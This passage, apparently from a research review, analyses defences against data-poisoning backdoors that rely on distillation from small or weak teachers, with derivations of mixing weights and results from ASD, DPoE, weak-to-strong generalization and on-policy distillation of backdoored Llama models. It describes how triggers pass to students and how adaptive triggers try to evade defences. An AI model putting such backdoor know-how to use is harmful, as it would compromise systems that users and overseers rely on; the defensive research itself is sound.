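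On this account, LfD's premise holds best for complex triggers, and the rival view holds for simple, frequent ones. A white square on 10% of CIFAR-10 images, the most common benchmark, belongs in the top row. If LfD's tests included such an attack, the teacher's size alone is unlikely to explain LfD's 0.67% ASR, and the weighting or the training schedule probably contributed.

### The missing size sweep

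An experiment could replace most of this inference by training a single architecture from scratch at many sizes on the same poisoned data and recording what each network predicts for the poisoned samples. None of the studies above does this. They report ASR, which does not show how the network classified the images on which the attack failed. ResNet-18's ASR of 42%, for example, does not show how many of the other triggered images the network assigned to their true class.

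A researcher who planted the poison knows the true label $y_j$ of each of the $m$ poisoned samples $\hat{x}_j$, and can compute how often a teacher $f$ recovers it:

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[f(\hat{x}_j) = y_j].$$

$R$ is best compared with the teacher's accuracy $A$ on the same images without the trigger. If $A$ is 75% and $R$ is 72%, the teacher has ignored the trigger and can correct the student on most poisoned samples, but if $R$ is only 4%, it has learned the backdoor. A teacher with $A$ at 30% and $R$ at 28% has also ignored the trigger, but it is too inaccurate to be useful. Because the student learns from soft predictions, it would also help to record how often the teacher gives the true class more probability than the target class, even when a third class has the highest probability.

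In clean-label attacks, even a backdoored teacher would score well on $R$, so the researcher would have to put the trigger on held-out images from other classes instead.

The sweep should vary width and depth separately, since they may affect the patch and the dog differently. It should start with networks much smaller than WideResNet-16-1 and save results after every epoch, to separate the effects of learning order and training time from those of capacity. It should also train the same networks on unpoisoned data, because a warped or blended dog is harder to recognise even for a clean network. Six widths, four triggers, four poisoning rates and three random seeds would require 288 poisoned runs, far fewer than the 11,120 backdoored models that Abad and colleagues trained.

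If the capacity argument is right, $R$ will stay close to $A$ over some range of teacher sizes where $A$ is high enough to be useful, even for a white square at a 10% poisoning rate. If small networks learn the trigger first, $R$ will collapse for the square at every size where $A$ is clearly above chance. If the four-variable account is right, there will be a usable range for warps and other complex triggers but none for frequent patches. Even then, the ranges for different triggers would need to overlap, because a defender has to choose the teacher's size before knowing which trigger is in the data.

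## Weighting the teacher against the labels

Even when the teacher recovers the true class of most poisoned samples, the student still learns the false labels if the teacher's predictions have too little weight in its loss. Giving them too much weight makes the student copy the teacher's mistakes on clean data.

### What the mixing weight does

At temperature 1, as explained earlier, the student trains on a single blended target. Let $y$ be the label, written as a one for the labelled class and zeros elsewhere, let $q$ be the teacher's probabilities, and let $w$ be the weight on the teacher ($\lambda$ in the distillation loss above). The target is

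$$t = (1-w)\,y + w\,q.$$

The student's raw scores, or logits, are $z_k$, and softmax turns them into probabilities $p_k$. Its loss is the cross-entropy $L = -\sum_k t_k \log p_k$. Because $\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$ and the entries of $t$ add up to one,

$$L = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - \sum_k t_k z_k, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - t_k.$$

The gradient is the student's prediction minus the target. Training raises the score of every class whose probability is below its target, lowers the others, and stops changing the scores once the prediction matches the target.

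Suppose the teacher gives the patched dog labelled "cat" a probability of 0.8 for "dog" and 0.05 for "cat", and $w = 0.7$. The target for "dog" is $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$. The target for "cat" is 0.3 from the label plus 0.035 from the teacher, or 0.335. If the student initially assigns equal probability to ten classes, its gradients are −0.46 for "dog" and −0.235 for "cat", so training raises both scores, but the "dog" score rises about twice as fast.

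More generally, let $a$ be the teacher's probability for the true class of a poisoned sample and $b$ its probability for the target label. A student that fits the blended target prefers the true class if

$$wa > (1-w) + wb, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad w > \frac{1}{1 + a - b}.$$

The weight the teacher needs depends only on the gap between $a$ and $b$. Even a perfect teacher, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, needs a weight above 0.5.

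| Teacher's probability for "dog" ($a$) | Teacher's probability for "cat" ($b$) | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05 | above 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | above 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | none up to 1 is enough |

Passing the threshold doesn't remove the backdoor completely. Suppose the teacher ignores the square and gives an unpatched dog the same probabilities, 0.8 for "dog" and 0.05 for "cat". With $w = 0.7$, the target for the unpatched dog is 0.86 "dog" and 0.035 "cat", or odds of about 25 to 1. For the patched dog the odds are only 1.7 to 1. A student that fits both targets learns that the square multiplies the odds of "cat" by about 15. If that effect carries over to new images, a test dog that the student rates 7 to 1 in favour of "dog" will be classified as "cat" when the attacker adds the square. At $w = 0.9$ the factor is just under 4, and it reaches 1 only at $w = 1$, where the labels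 have no weight.

This seems to favour a weight close to 1. The trouble is the clean data.

### Why one weight is not enough

If the teacher gives a correctly labelled dog behind a fence 0.2 for "dog" and 0.7 for "horse", the student's targets are $(1-w) + 0.2w$ for "dog" and $0.7w$ for "horse", so any weight above 0.67 trains the student to predict "horse". At $w = 0.7$, the weight that corrected the target for the first patched dog in the table, this clean dog's target is 0.44 "dog" and 0.49 "horse".

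Lowering the weight to 0.6 would get both pictures right, but the patched dog with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.3$ would stay a "cat". With a fixed weight $w$, the teacher overrides the label whenever it favours another class over the label by more than $(1-w)/w$. The teacher's gap is 0.75 for one patched dog, 0.5 for the clean dog and 0.2 for the other patched dog. Because the clean dog's gap lies between those of the two patched dogs, no fixed weight handles all three correctly.

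Hard clean samples can also outnumber poisoned ones. In a training set of 50,000 images with 10% poison, a teacher that classifies 80% of the clean images correctly disagrees with 9,000 correct labels. Even if it also disagrees with all 5,000 false labels, 64% of its disagreements are its own mistakes. At a poisoning rate of 1%, that share rises to 95%.

This is why methods such as LfD use dynamic weights. Ideally, $w$ would be close to 1 on poisoned samples and close to 0 on hard clean ones. Changing $w$ during training doesn't achieve this if all samples still share the same weight at any given time. But the teacher disagrees with the label on both kinds of sample, so a weighting rule needs some other signal to tell them apart.

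### Average error and teacher confidence

Researchers who work on accidental label errors use the same blended target. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Distillation*, collected 480,000 images in 780 classes, with training labels that came largely from the titles and tags of Flickr photos. They trained the teacher on a small clean set and chose one weight for the whole dataset. Let $R_y$ be the average squared distance between the given labels and the true ones, and $R_s$ the same for the teacher's predictions. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the blended target has an average error of

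$$R(w) = (1-w)^2 R_y + w^2 R_s,$$

which is smallest at

$$w = \frac{R_y}{R_y + R_s}.$$

The better the teacher is compared with the labels, the more the student should follow it. (Strictly, unrelated errors are not enough for this formula. When the label and the teacher are both wrong, both take probability away from the true class, which adds a positive term that the formula leaves out.)

This rule is a poor defence against a backdoor because it minimises average error, while the harm comes from a small group of samples that share a trigger. A wrong label is at a squared distance of 2 from the right one, so poisoning 10% of the labels makes $R_y = 0.2$. A teacher that makes confident predictions and gets 20% of them wrong has $R_s = 0.4$. The rule then gives the teacher a weight of one third, which is below the 0.5 that even a perfect prediction needs to override a false label. With 1%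 of the labels poisoned, the weight falls to about 0.05. Because most labels are correct, the rule gives the labels most of the weight, and the student learns the few false ones too.

The formula gives a weight above 0.5 only if the teacher is more accurate than the labels. In *Training Classifiers that are Universally Robust to All Label Noise Levels*, Xu, Quek and Chong (2021) similarly state that this kind of distillation improves the student only if the teacher's error rate is lower than the share of wrong labels. At a 10% poisoning rate, the teacher would need over 90% accuracy, which would be hard to reach with a network chosen for its small capacity.

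The assumption of unrelated errors is also a problem for LfD. Li and colleagues trained their teacher without the noisy labels. They contrast this with bootstrapping, which uses a model's own earlier predictions as the second source. They argue that blending the labels with those predictions is hardly better than using the labels alone, because the predictions are highly correlated with the labels the model trained on. LfD's teacher also trains on the false labels, so the same objection applies except to the extent that the teacher fails to fit them.

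Xu and colleagues let the weight depend on the sample, using the teacher's confidence:

$$w(x) = \begin{cases} \lambda & \text{if } \max_k q_k(x) \ge \eta, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $\lambda = 0.7$ and a confidence threshold $\eta$ of 0.75, the student correctly follows the teacher on the patched dog with $a = 0.8$ and correctly ignores it on the dog behind the fence. But it also ignores the teacher on the patched dog with $a = 0.5$, and it would still follow the teacher when the teacher confidently mistakes a clean dog for a horse.

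The rule also needs a teacher that is usually right when it is confident. A teacher trained on poisoned data may be most confident on samples that contain the trigger, and the rule then gives full weight to a prediction that repeats the false label. Xu and colleagues build their teacher from a subset of the data that they know to be correct. For each class, they train a group of yes-or-no classifiers and add the noisy samples that enough of these classifiers accept. They repeat this process, relabelling samples as they go, and train the teacher on the enlarged set.

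Their full method reached 77.70% accuracy on Clothing1M, 2.94 points above the previous best. Clothing1M is a collection of over a million shop photographs with automatic labels. On CIFAR-10, the method generally beat competing methods when 50% to 90% of the images in five of the ten classes carried the label of a similar class. This made 25% to 45% of all the labels wrong, so even a fairly inaccurate teacher could be better than the labels. Poisoned datasets usually have far fewer false labels.

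### Weights from a model that has learned the shortcut

A second family of rules uses the weak model to find samples that a shortcut can explain. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train two networks side by side on data with an accidental bias, such as handwritten digits in which nearly every 7 has the same colour. One network is meant to learn the bias and the other the real task. The second network's loss on each sample gets the weight

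$$W(x) = \frac{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x), y)}{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x), y) + \mathrm{CE}(f_D(x), y)},$$

where $f_B$ is the biased network and $f_D$ the debiased one. If colour alone gives away the label, the biased network has a low loss and the sample gets little weight. If the colour is misleading, the biased network fails and the sample gets a weight close to 1.

The biased network gets its bias from its loss function and not from a small size. With $p_y$ the probability it gives to the label and $r$ a setting between 0 and 1, it minimises the generalised cross-entropy

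$$\mathrm{GCE} = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,r}}{r},$$

whose gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y^{\,r}$. At $r = 0.5$, a sample whose label already has a probability of 0.81 keeps 90% of its usual gradient, while one at 0.01 keeps only 10%. Whatever the network learns early therefore gets reinforced, and the difficult samples hardly affect it.

This loss mattered a great deal. The table gives accuracy on test images without the bias, after training on data in which 99% of the samples fit the bias. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, the bias is a type of image corruption paired with each class.

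| Method | Coloured digits | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 50.3% | 22.7% |
| Two networks, biased one trained with cross-entropy | 49.9% | 25.2% |
| Two networks, biased one trained with GCE | 74.0% | 41.4% |

With the ordinary loss, the biased network also learned part of the real task, so its failures no longer identified the right samples. A small network trained normally on poisoned data could have the same problem, because it will probably learn the easier real features along with the trigger.

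Weights based on comparing losses can also be unstable in practice, because when both networks fit a sample well, the weight is a ratio of two tiny numbers. *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) says that stabilising this ratio distorts the weights, and proposes a different weighting that avoids such measures.

DPoE, the text defence with a trigger-only model, also shrinks the larger network's updates on samples that a shortcut explains. With $\hat{p}$ the combined prediction of its two models, the gradient on the main model's scores is

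$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \hat{p}_k - y_k.$$

DPoE uses the small model to change the prediction, rather than the target as in distillation. It doesn't require the true class of a poisoned sample, because it only has to keep the main model from learning from that sample.

One of the denoising techniques that Liu and colleagues tested also gives less weight to samples that the trigger-only model predicts with high confidence. Its effect on attacks with a syntactic trigger was mixed. On SST-2's film reviews, it lowered the attack success rate from 29.1% to 14.7% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. On AG News, which contains news articles in four topics, the attack success rate rose from 12.7% to 15.2%, but clean accuracy improved from 90.3% to 93.7%. When the training data contained no poison, accuracy on three datasets stayed within half a point of normal fine-tuning. That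 is reassuring for a defender who doesn't know whether there is an attack, and it makes sense because a model can usually learn less from its easiest samples without losing much accuracy.

We can compare the rules on the same pictures. Suppose the larger network gives 0.5 each to the label and to the alternative that the weak model scores highest. The confidence rule uses $\lambda = 0.7$ and $\eta = 0.75$ as before, and DPoE uses $\beta = 1$. The DPoE column shows the push towards the given label, which would be 0.5 if the larger network trained alone.

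| Picture and weak model's prediction | Confidence: weight on teacher | *Learning from Failure*: weight on label | DPoE: push towards label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched dog labelled "cat": 0.8 dog, 0.05 cat | 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Patched dog labelled "cat": 0.1 dog, 0.85 cat | 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Clean dog behind a fence: 0.2 dog, 0.7 horse | 0 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

All three keep the correct label on the clean dog, but they differ on the patched dogs. If the weak model has not learned to associate the square with "cat", the confidence rule corrects the false label, while the other two push the larger network towards "cat", and DPoE pushes almost twice as hard as ordinary training does. If the weak model has learned that association, the confidence rule passes the backdoor to the larger network, while the other two block it.

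A disagreement between a weak model and a label calls for opposite responses depending on whether the weak model has learned the trigger, so a defender has to determine that before choosing a rule. DPoE and *Learning from Failure* deliberately push the weak model towards the shortcut, which makes it easier to predict whether the model has learned the trigger. LfD has to rely on the small network not learning a trigger that nobody has seen.

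### Separating hard clean samples from poisoned ones

The rules so far are based on what a model predicts at one moment, but *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) uses how fast the loss on a sample falls. Its method, ASD, sorts the training set into a clean pool, whose labels it uses, and a polluted pool, whose labels it discards. The network still learns from the pictures in the polluted pool through semi-supervised learning, which trains on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled data. In terms of the blended target, ASD gives each label either full weight or none.

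The method has three stages, which on CIFAR-10 end after 60, 90 and 120 epochs:

1. Put ten trusted images per class in the clean pool and treat the whole training set as polluted. As training goes on, move the samples with the lowest loss in each class into the clean pool, a few more every few epochs.
2. Choose the samples with the lowest loss from the dataset as a whole instead of class by class. This lets in fewer poisoned samples, which would otherwise fill up the target class's share.
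3. Look for hard clean samples among those that still have a high loss.

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, a low loss early in training was a sign of poison because the network was learning from every label. ASD's network starts from trusted images and, in the first two stages, hasn't learned from most of the false labels, so a patched dog labelled "cat" has a high loss, but so does the dog behind the fence.

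To separate them, ASD makes a temporary copy of the network and trains it for one epoch on the entire poisoned dataset, labels included. If $\theta$ stands for the weights before this epoch and $\theta'$ for those after it, the method computes how much the loss on each sample has fallen:

$$\Delta_i = \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) - \ell(f_{\theta'}(x_i), y_i).$$

The copy learns the white square quickly, so the loss on patched dogs might drop from 4 to 0.5. The dog behind the fence has no such shortcut, so its loss might drop only from 4 to 3.6. ASD puts the samples with the *smallest* drop in the clean pool. It then deletes the copy, so the backdoor never reaches the real network. Easy clean samples also enter the clean pool, because their loss was already near zero and could barely drop.

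With ResNet-18 and six attacks, ASD had the following averages:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, ASD | ASR, ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2% | 93.3% | 1.1% |
| GTSRB | 97.4% | 97.0% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet subset | 80.0% | 82.7% | 0.3% |

The hard clean samples improved accuracy a lot. Without the third stage, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached only about 80%. *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, which does not treat these samples specially, averaged 88.7% on CIFAR-10 in the same comparison, but took only about a third of ASD's training time.

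ASD needs a small pool of trusted images, which don't have to come from the same source as the training set. When the starting pool for CIFAR-10 was 100 ImageNet images, clean accuracy stayed above 92% and the ASR was at most 3.5% across four attacks. ASD still worked with up to three poisoned images in the pool. With four, the blended-image attack succeeded 99.9% of the time and the clean-label attack 98.9%, while the patch and warp attacks still failed. A defender who gathers these images carelessly could lose protection against some attacks without any warning.

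An attacker who knows about the third stage could design a trigger whose loss falls slowly. The researchers tried this by optimising the trigger against a clean network. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time without a defence but 1.4% of the time against ASD, probably because the trigger worked less well on a different network from the one used to design it. Zhu and colleagues gave a similar explanation when their slow triggers failed.

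LfD could in principle use this signal to give less weight to any label that the teacher learns unusually fast. But if the teacher's loss on patched dog pictures falls quickly, it is learning to classify them as cats, so its predictions would be useless as targets for those pictures. The teacher could still detect poison, as in ASD, but the student would need another source for the true class.

### A gate on a backdoored teacher

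*On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures how much ordinary ability a defender of language models gives up by filtering the teacher more strictly. An important difference from LfD is that the attacker poisons the *teacher*, fine-tuning it to comply with harmful requests whenever the prompt contains a certain uncommon word. The student starts without the backdoor. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. There are no labels to mix in, so the teacher has a weight of 1 throughout.

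Both models were versions of Llama-3.2-3B. With the trigger in only 2% of the prompts, the student complied with 89.2% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. The backdoor still passed to the student when the researchers removed every harmful answer before the teacher scored the rest, so the teacher's probabilities alone could transmit it. This is the case in the first table where no weight helps, because the teacher itself gives the attacker's output the higher probability.

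Their defence replaces the teacher's prediction when it looks suspicious. The defender finds uncommon words in the prompt, swaps them for synonyms with the help of a language model, and runs the teacher on both versions. Let $q_k$ be the teacher's distribution for the next token given the original prompt and $q_k^R$ the distribution given the reworded one. The gate measures the difference $s_k$ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, and applies a threshold $\tau$:

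$$\tilde{q}_k = \begin{cases} q_k^R & \text{if } s_k > \tau, \\ q_k & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The student then trains on $\tilde{q}_k$. Comparing a question with its reworded version partly avoids the problem of hard clean samples. Replacing "orchid" with "flower" leaves a difficult question difficult, so the teacher's uncertainty should be similar for both versions, whereas a trigger works in only one.

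It doesn't avoid the problem completely, since synonyms change the teacher's predictions a little even when nothing is wrong, and a strict gate discards these harmless differences too. The table shows results for five thresholds. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Threshold $\tau$ | ASR | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 55.7% | 53.2% |
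| 0.0025 | 15.0% | 71.3% | 59.8% |
| 0.005 | 24.2% | 73.1% | 61.7% |
| 0.01 | 31.7% | 75.0% | 62.8% |
| 0.02 | 40.0% | 78.1% | 64.3% |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.02 improved the IFEval score by 22 points but also made the attack success rate six times as high. Fu and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.0025, which gave an attack success rate of 15.0%, about half the 30.8% of the best rival defence they tested.

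A real defender can't measure the ASR and sees only the IFEval and MMLU scores, which both improve at every step as the threshold rises. A defender who tuned the gate on those scores would choose the least safe setting in the table.

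## Whether a large student can surpass a small teacher

A teacher too small to store the backdoor is usually also worse at the real task, and a student that copied it closely would be no better. LfD's loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was under 1%, so its student probably did not inherit much of this weakness. Earlier research on weak teachers shows how a student can avoid inheriting it, but the findings are less reassuring when the teacher has learned the trigger.

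### Reversed distillation

Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, reversed the usual roles in distillation by training a small network first, then training a larger one on the correct labels plus the small network's soft predictions. All the larger networks improved on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The table shows some of the pairs.

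| Small teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Large student | Student alone | Student with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 68.4% | ResNet-18 | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 68.4% | ResNet-50 | 78.2% | 79.3% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 70.3% | DenseNet-121 | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 75.9% | ResNeXt-29 | 81.0% | 81.6% |

As a teacher, MobileNetV2 improved ResNet-18 at least as much as ResNet-50 did, although ResNet-50 is almost ten points more accurate. Gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller. A plain five-layer teacher with 87.1% accuracy raised ResNet-18 from 95.1% to 95.3%, a gain not much larger than the variation between runs.

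Much worse teachers also helped. Yuan and colleagues stopped training a ResNet-18 after one epoch, at 15.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100's test images, and used it to teach MobileNetV2. The student's accuracy rose by 2.3 points, compared with 2.7 from a fully trained ResNet-18. However, the researchers chose the distillation settings by search, which can limit the harm from a bad teacher by giving it little weight.

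They explain these gains by label smoothing, a standard technique that moves a little probability from the labelled class to all the others. With $K$ classes and a weight $w$, the training target for class $k$ is

$$t_k = (1-w)\,y_k + \frac{w}{K}.$$

Label smoothing uses the blended target from distillation, with a teacher that gives every class the same probability. This teacher provides no information about the task, but it helps keep the student from becoming overconfident, which often improves accuracy on new images.

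If this were the whole explanation, the teacher would not help against a backdoor. To override a false label, a teacher must give the true class a higher probability than the others, and a uniform teacher gives every class the same probability. A weak teacher can therefore improve a student's clean accuracy without correcting any poisoned samples.

Label smoothing probably isn't the whole explanation. On its own, it improved ResNet-18 about as much as a ResNet-50 teacher did, but it improved MobileNetV2 by only 0.9 points, about a third of the gain from a real teacher. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) also found that distilled students beat a student trained with label smoothing. *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing* (Sultan, 2023) disputes the comparison because label smoothing makes predictions less certain, while distillation from a larger or equal-sized teacher almost always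 made the student more certain than normal training did. Sultan found that this effect depends on the two networks' relative capacities, so distillation from a small teacher may still resemble label smoothing.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

In reversed distillation, the student still sees the correct labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a student without them. They fine-tuned a small pretrained language model on the correct labels for half of a dataset and had it label the other half. They then fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on the small model's labels, including its mistakes. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling on its performance.

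Their measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}.$$

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. In one image experiment, the teacher was AlexNet, with 56.6% accuracy on ImageNet. The student was a linear classifier on top of a ResNet-50 that had learned its features without labels. It reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with correct ones, so the PGR was 4.1/7.1, or 58%. A stronger student, a vision transformer, reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, a PGR of 42%.

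Results for language models varied by task:

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language classification datasets | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

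Burns and colleagues improved the results on the language datasets by adding a confidence term, which rewards the student for trusting its own predictions. If $q$ is the teacher's prediction, $\hat{p}$ is the student's current prediction rounded to a definite answer, and $v$ is the weight on that answer, the target becomes

$$t = (1-v)\,q + v\,\hat{p}.$$

The weight starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the term raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes.

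On poisoned data, the confidence term would reinforce whichever answer the student already gives. Suppose a backdoored teacher gives the patched dog 0.1 for "dog" and 0.85 for "cat", and $v = 0.75$. If the student currently predicts "dog", the target is 0.78 "dog", and the term reinforces the correct answer. If the student has already learned to associate the square with "cat", the target is 0.96 "cat". A pretrained student might predict "dog" from the start, but a student trained from scratch cannot recognise dogs at first and could learn the association while $v$ is still small.

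*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds conditions to the original result. It derives bounds on the student's error and concludes that the weak teacher must generalise well and have well-calibrated confidence, and that the student must not train too long on the teacher's labels. A teacher that has learned the trigger can look well calibrated on clean images while being confidently wrong on patched ones.

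*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) analyses the gain in terms of complementary knowledge, meaning that each model has learned things the other hasn't. This could explain how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% when trained by a teacher with 70%. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the student's share of the knowledge came from pretraining. If LfD's student starts from random weights, it has to learn what the teacher lacks from the given labels. Most of these are correct, which helps the student surpass the teacher, but some are poisoned.

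### Random errors and consistent errors

Suppose a teacher labels 70% of dogs "dog" and spreads the rest evenly over nine other classes, with no pattern that the student can detect. The student's average loss on dogs is lowest when it predicts "dog" with probability 0.70 and each other class with probability about 0.03. A student that learns these probabilities classifies every dog correctly, although its teacher mislabelled 30% of them.

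Now suppose the teacher labels 95% of ordinary dogs "dog" and 95% of patched dogs "cat". A student that can detect the patch reduces its loss by treating the two groups differently. It learns to assign a probability of 0.95 to "dog" for ordinary dogs and to "cat" for patched ones. Because this averages out the teacher's random errors, the student's accuracy on ordinary dogs rises from the teacher's 95% to 100%, but its attack success rate on patched dogs also rises from 95% to 100%.

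Any large image network can detect a white square. If the student could not, it would have to give all dogs the same prediction. If 10% of the dogs were patched, that prediction would be about 0.86 "dog", and the backdoor would disappear.

A small teacher's ordinary mistakes fall between these extremes. It may always mistake a dog behind a fence for a horse, but the rule that produces this mistake is complicated and hard for another network to copy. Burns and colleagues found that their students copied some of the teacher's errors, but larger students copied fewer, even though they had more capacity to copy them.

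Burns and colleagues also tested the effect of error type directly. In one experiment, the teacher was a linear classifier that used some of the student's input features, so the student could reproduce the teacher's errors exactly, and it hardly improved on the teacher. When they instead used correct labels and flipped enough at random to match the teacher's accuracy, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In another test, they flipped the labels of the longest texts, and students learned this simple error much faster than they learned a real weak model's mistakes.

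The most extreme test in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" is also the closest to a backdoor trigger. It added a sentence to every prompt stating the weak model's answer, so the student could copy the teacher by reading it. Average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 20% to 0.2%, or from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence term. The white square also gives away the teacher's answer if the teacher has learned the backdoor. But it appears in only a small share of the images, whereas every prompt in the test contained the answer, so the student can still surpass its teacher on the rest of the images.

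### When a student cannot copy its teacher's mistakes

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains the student's advantage in terms of each input's neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text. The student is robust on an input if it gives the same answer to that input and all its neighbours. If a mislabelled review has many correctly labelled neighbours, a robust student can't copy the mistake without also getting the neighbours wrong. That would increase its training loss, so the student tends to correct the mistake instead.

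For inputs of one true class, let $e$ be the teacher's error rate, which must be below one half, and let $\rho$ be the share of inputs on which the student is not robust. The expansion $c$ measures how well the neighbourhoods connect correctly labelled inputs to mislabelled ones. If the student's disagreement with the teacher and its lack of robustness are small enough, then

$$\text{student's true error} \le \text{disagreement with teacher} + e\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2e}{1-2e}\,\rho.$$

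With $e = 0.1$, $c = 0.9$, a fully robust student and 10% disagreement, the bound is 6.5%, so the student must be better than its teacher.

Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews with a deliberately crude teacher. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and left ties unlabelled. The student was a linear classifier using features from a pretrained language model. On negative reviews that the teacher had labelled, the teacher was wrong 11% of the time and the student 4%. On positive ones, where the measured expansion was much lower, the teacher was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%.

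The type of student also matters. Lang and colleagues point out that a classifier that counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduce the teacher exactly. The pretrained features make this harder because they don't isolate the two words.

The theorem offers no protection if the teacher and student have both learned the square. Suppose the teacher's only mistakes are patched dogs labelled "cat", and the student copies them all. If the student classifies a dog correctly and robustly, it also labels all of that dog's neighbours "dog", so none of them is a mislabelled patched dog. No positive $c$ then satisfies the theorem's condition, however the neighbourhoods are defined. The student can copy the backdoor without making more errors on clean dogs.

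### Students of a teacher that has learned a shortcut

A student can still rely on a shortcut less than its teacher does. Liu, Dong and Lei studied this in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), using datasets such as Waterbirds, in which the background usually indicates the type of bird. About 5% of the training images break this pattern, for example by showing a waterbird on land.

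The student beat its teacher on all four datasets when the teacher's labelled data and the student's unlabelled data had the same small share of such exceptions. It also improved accuracy on the worst group in the three datasets where that group was clearly defined. The student's advantage shrank as the difference between the two shares grew. LfD's teacher and student use the same dataset, so their shares should match, which favours the student.

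However, the exceptions in Waterbirds have correct labels, so the teacher can learn from them that the background is unreliable. A poisoned dataset normally has no patched dog labelled "dog", so no example directly contradicts the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. Liu and colleagues also froze pretrained networks and trained only the final classifier, so the student had useful features from the start.

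When the shares differed, retraining the student on the samples it was most confident about improved its performance. Average accuracy rose in 67 of 70 comparisons. This retraining could backfire on poisoned data, where the samples the student is most confident about may be the patched ones.

Other studies start with a backdoored teacher and measure whether its students inherit the backdoor. In *BackWeak* (2025), an attack on image classifiers, the backdoor passed reliably to students whether they were distilled from the teacher's predictions, its internal features, or the relations between samples. The students included compact networks such as MobileNetV2, so the study did not specifically test small teachers with larger students. Fu and colleagues found that language models inherited backdoors across several tasks, model families and sizes, although the effect varied in strength.

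Whether a student inherits a backdoor also depends on how it is trained. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) studies a trigger that makes a model refuse to answer. At low poisoning rates, the attack success rate stayed near zero for students that learned from their own answers, because they almost never began a refusal for the teacher to reinforce. Students trained on the teacher's answers learned the backdoor earlier. An image classifier in LfD's position is closer to the second group, because it sees the teacher's prediction for every poisoned image from the start.

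A brief search found no experiment that trains a small image network on poisoned data until it learns the trigger, then uses it to teach a larger network. The closest evidence is Huo and Wolter's test with teachers and students on poisoned data, in which the more accurate teacher produced an accurate student with a high attack success rate (ASR). A direct test would report clean accuracy and ASR for both networks, and repeat the training with an equally accurate teacher whose errors are random. If consistent errors are the problem, both students should surpass their teachers on clean images, but only the student of the backdoored teacher should have a high ASR.

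## Results by type of trigger

A student is likely to inherit a backdoor if its small teacher has learned one, and some triggers should be easier for small networks to learn than others. The abstract of *Learning from Distinction* (LfD) gives only one average per dataset, so it doesn't show how much the type of trigger matters. The best substitute is the results for related defences, whose papers report each attack separately.

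None of these defences trains a small teacher the way LfD does. Most use a weak model to absorb the trigger, so LfD should do badly on the triggers they handle well. The papers also use different networks, versions of the attacks and amounts of trusted data, so comparing their figures doesn't show which method is best.

### What an unpoisoned model scores

LfD's ASR of 0.67% on CIFAR-10 was about what a clean classifier might score through ordinary mistakes. If a clean model gets a share $e$ of the triggered inputs wrong and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong classes, then with $K$ classes

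$$\text{ASR}_{\text{clean}} \approx \frac{e}{K-1}.$$

Ordinary classification mistakes usually add little to the measured attack success rate when there are ten classes, but with two classes, every mistake on an input from the non-target class counts as a successful attack. A text trigger can also change what the text means. An extra sentence may make a negative review sound milder, and a paraphrase may lose the word that made it negative.

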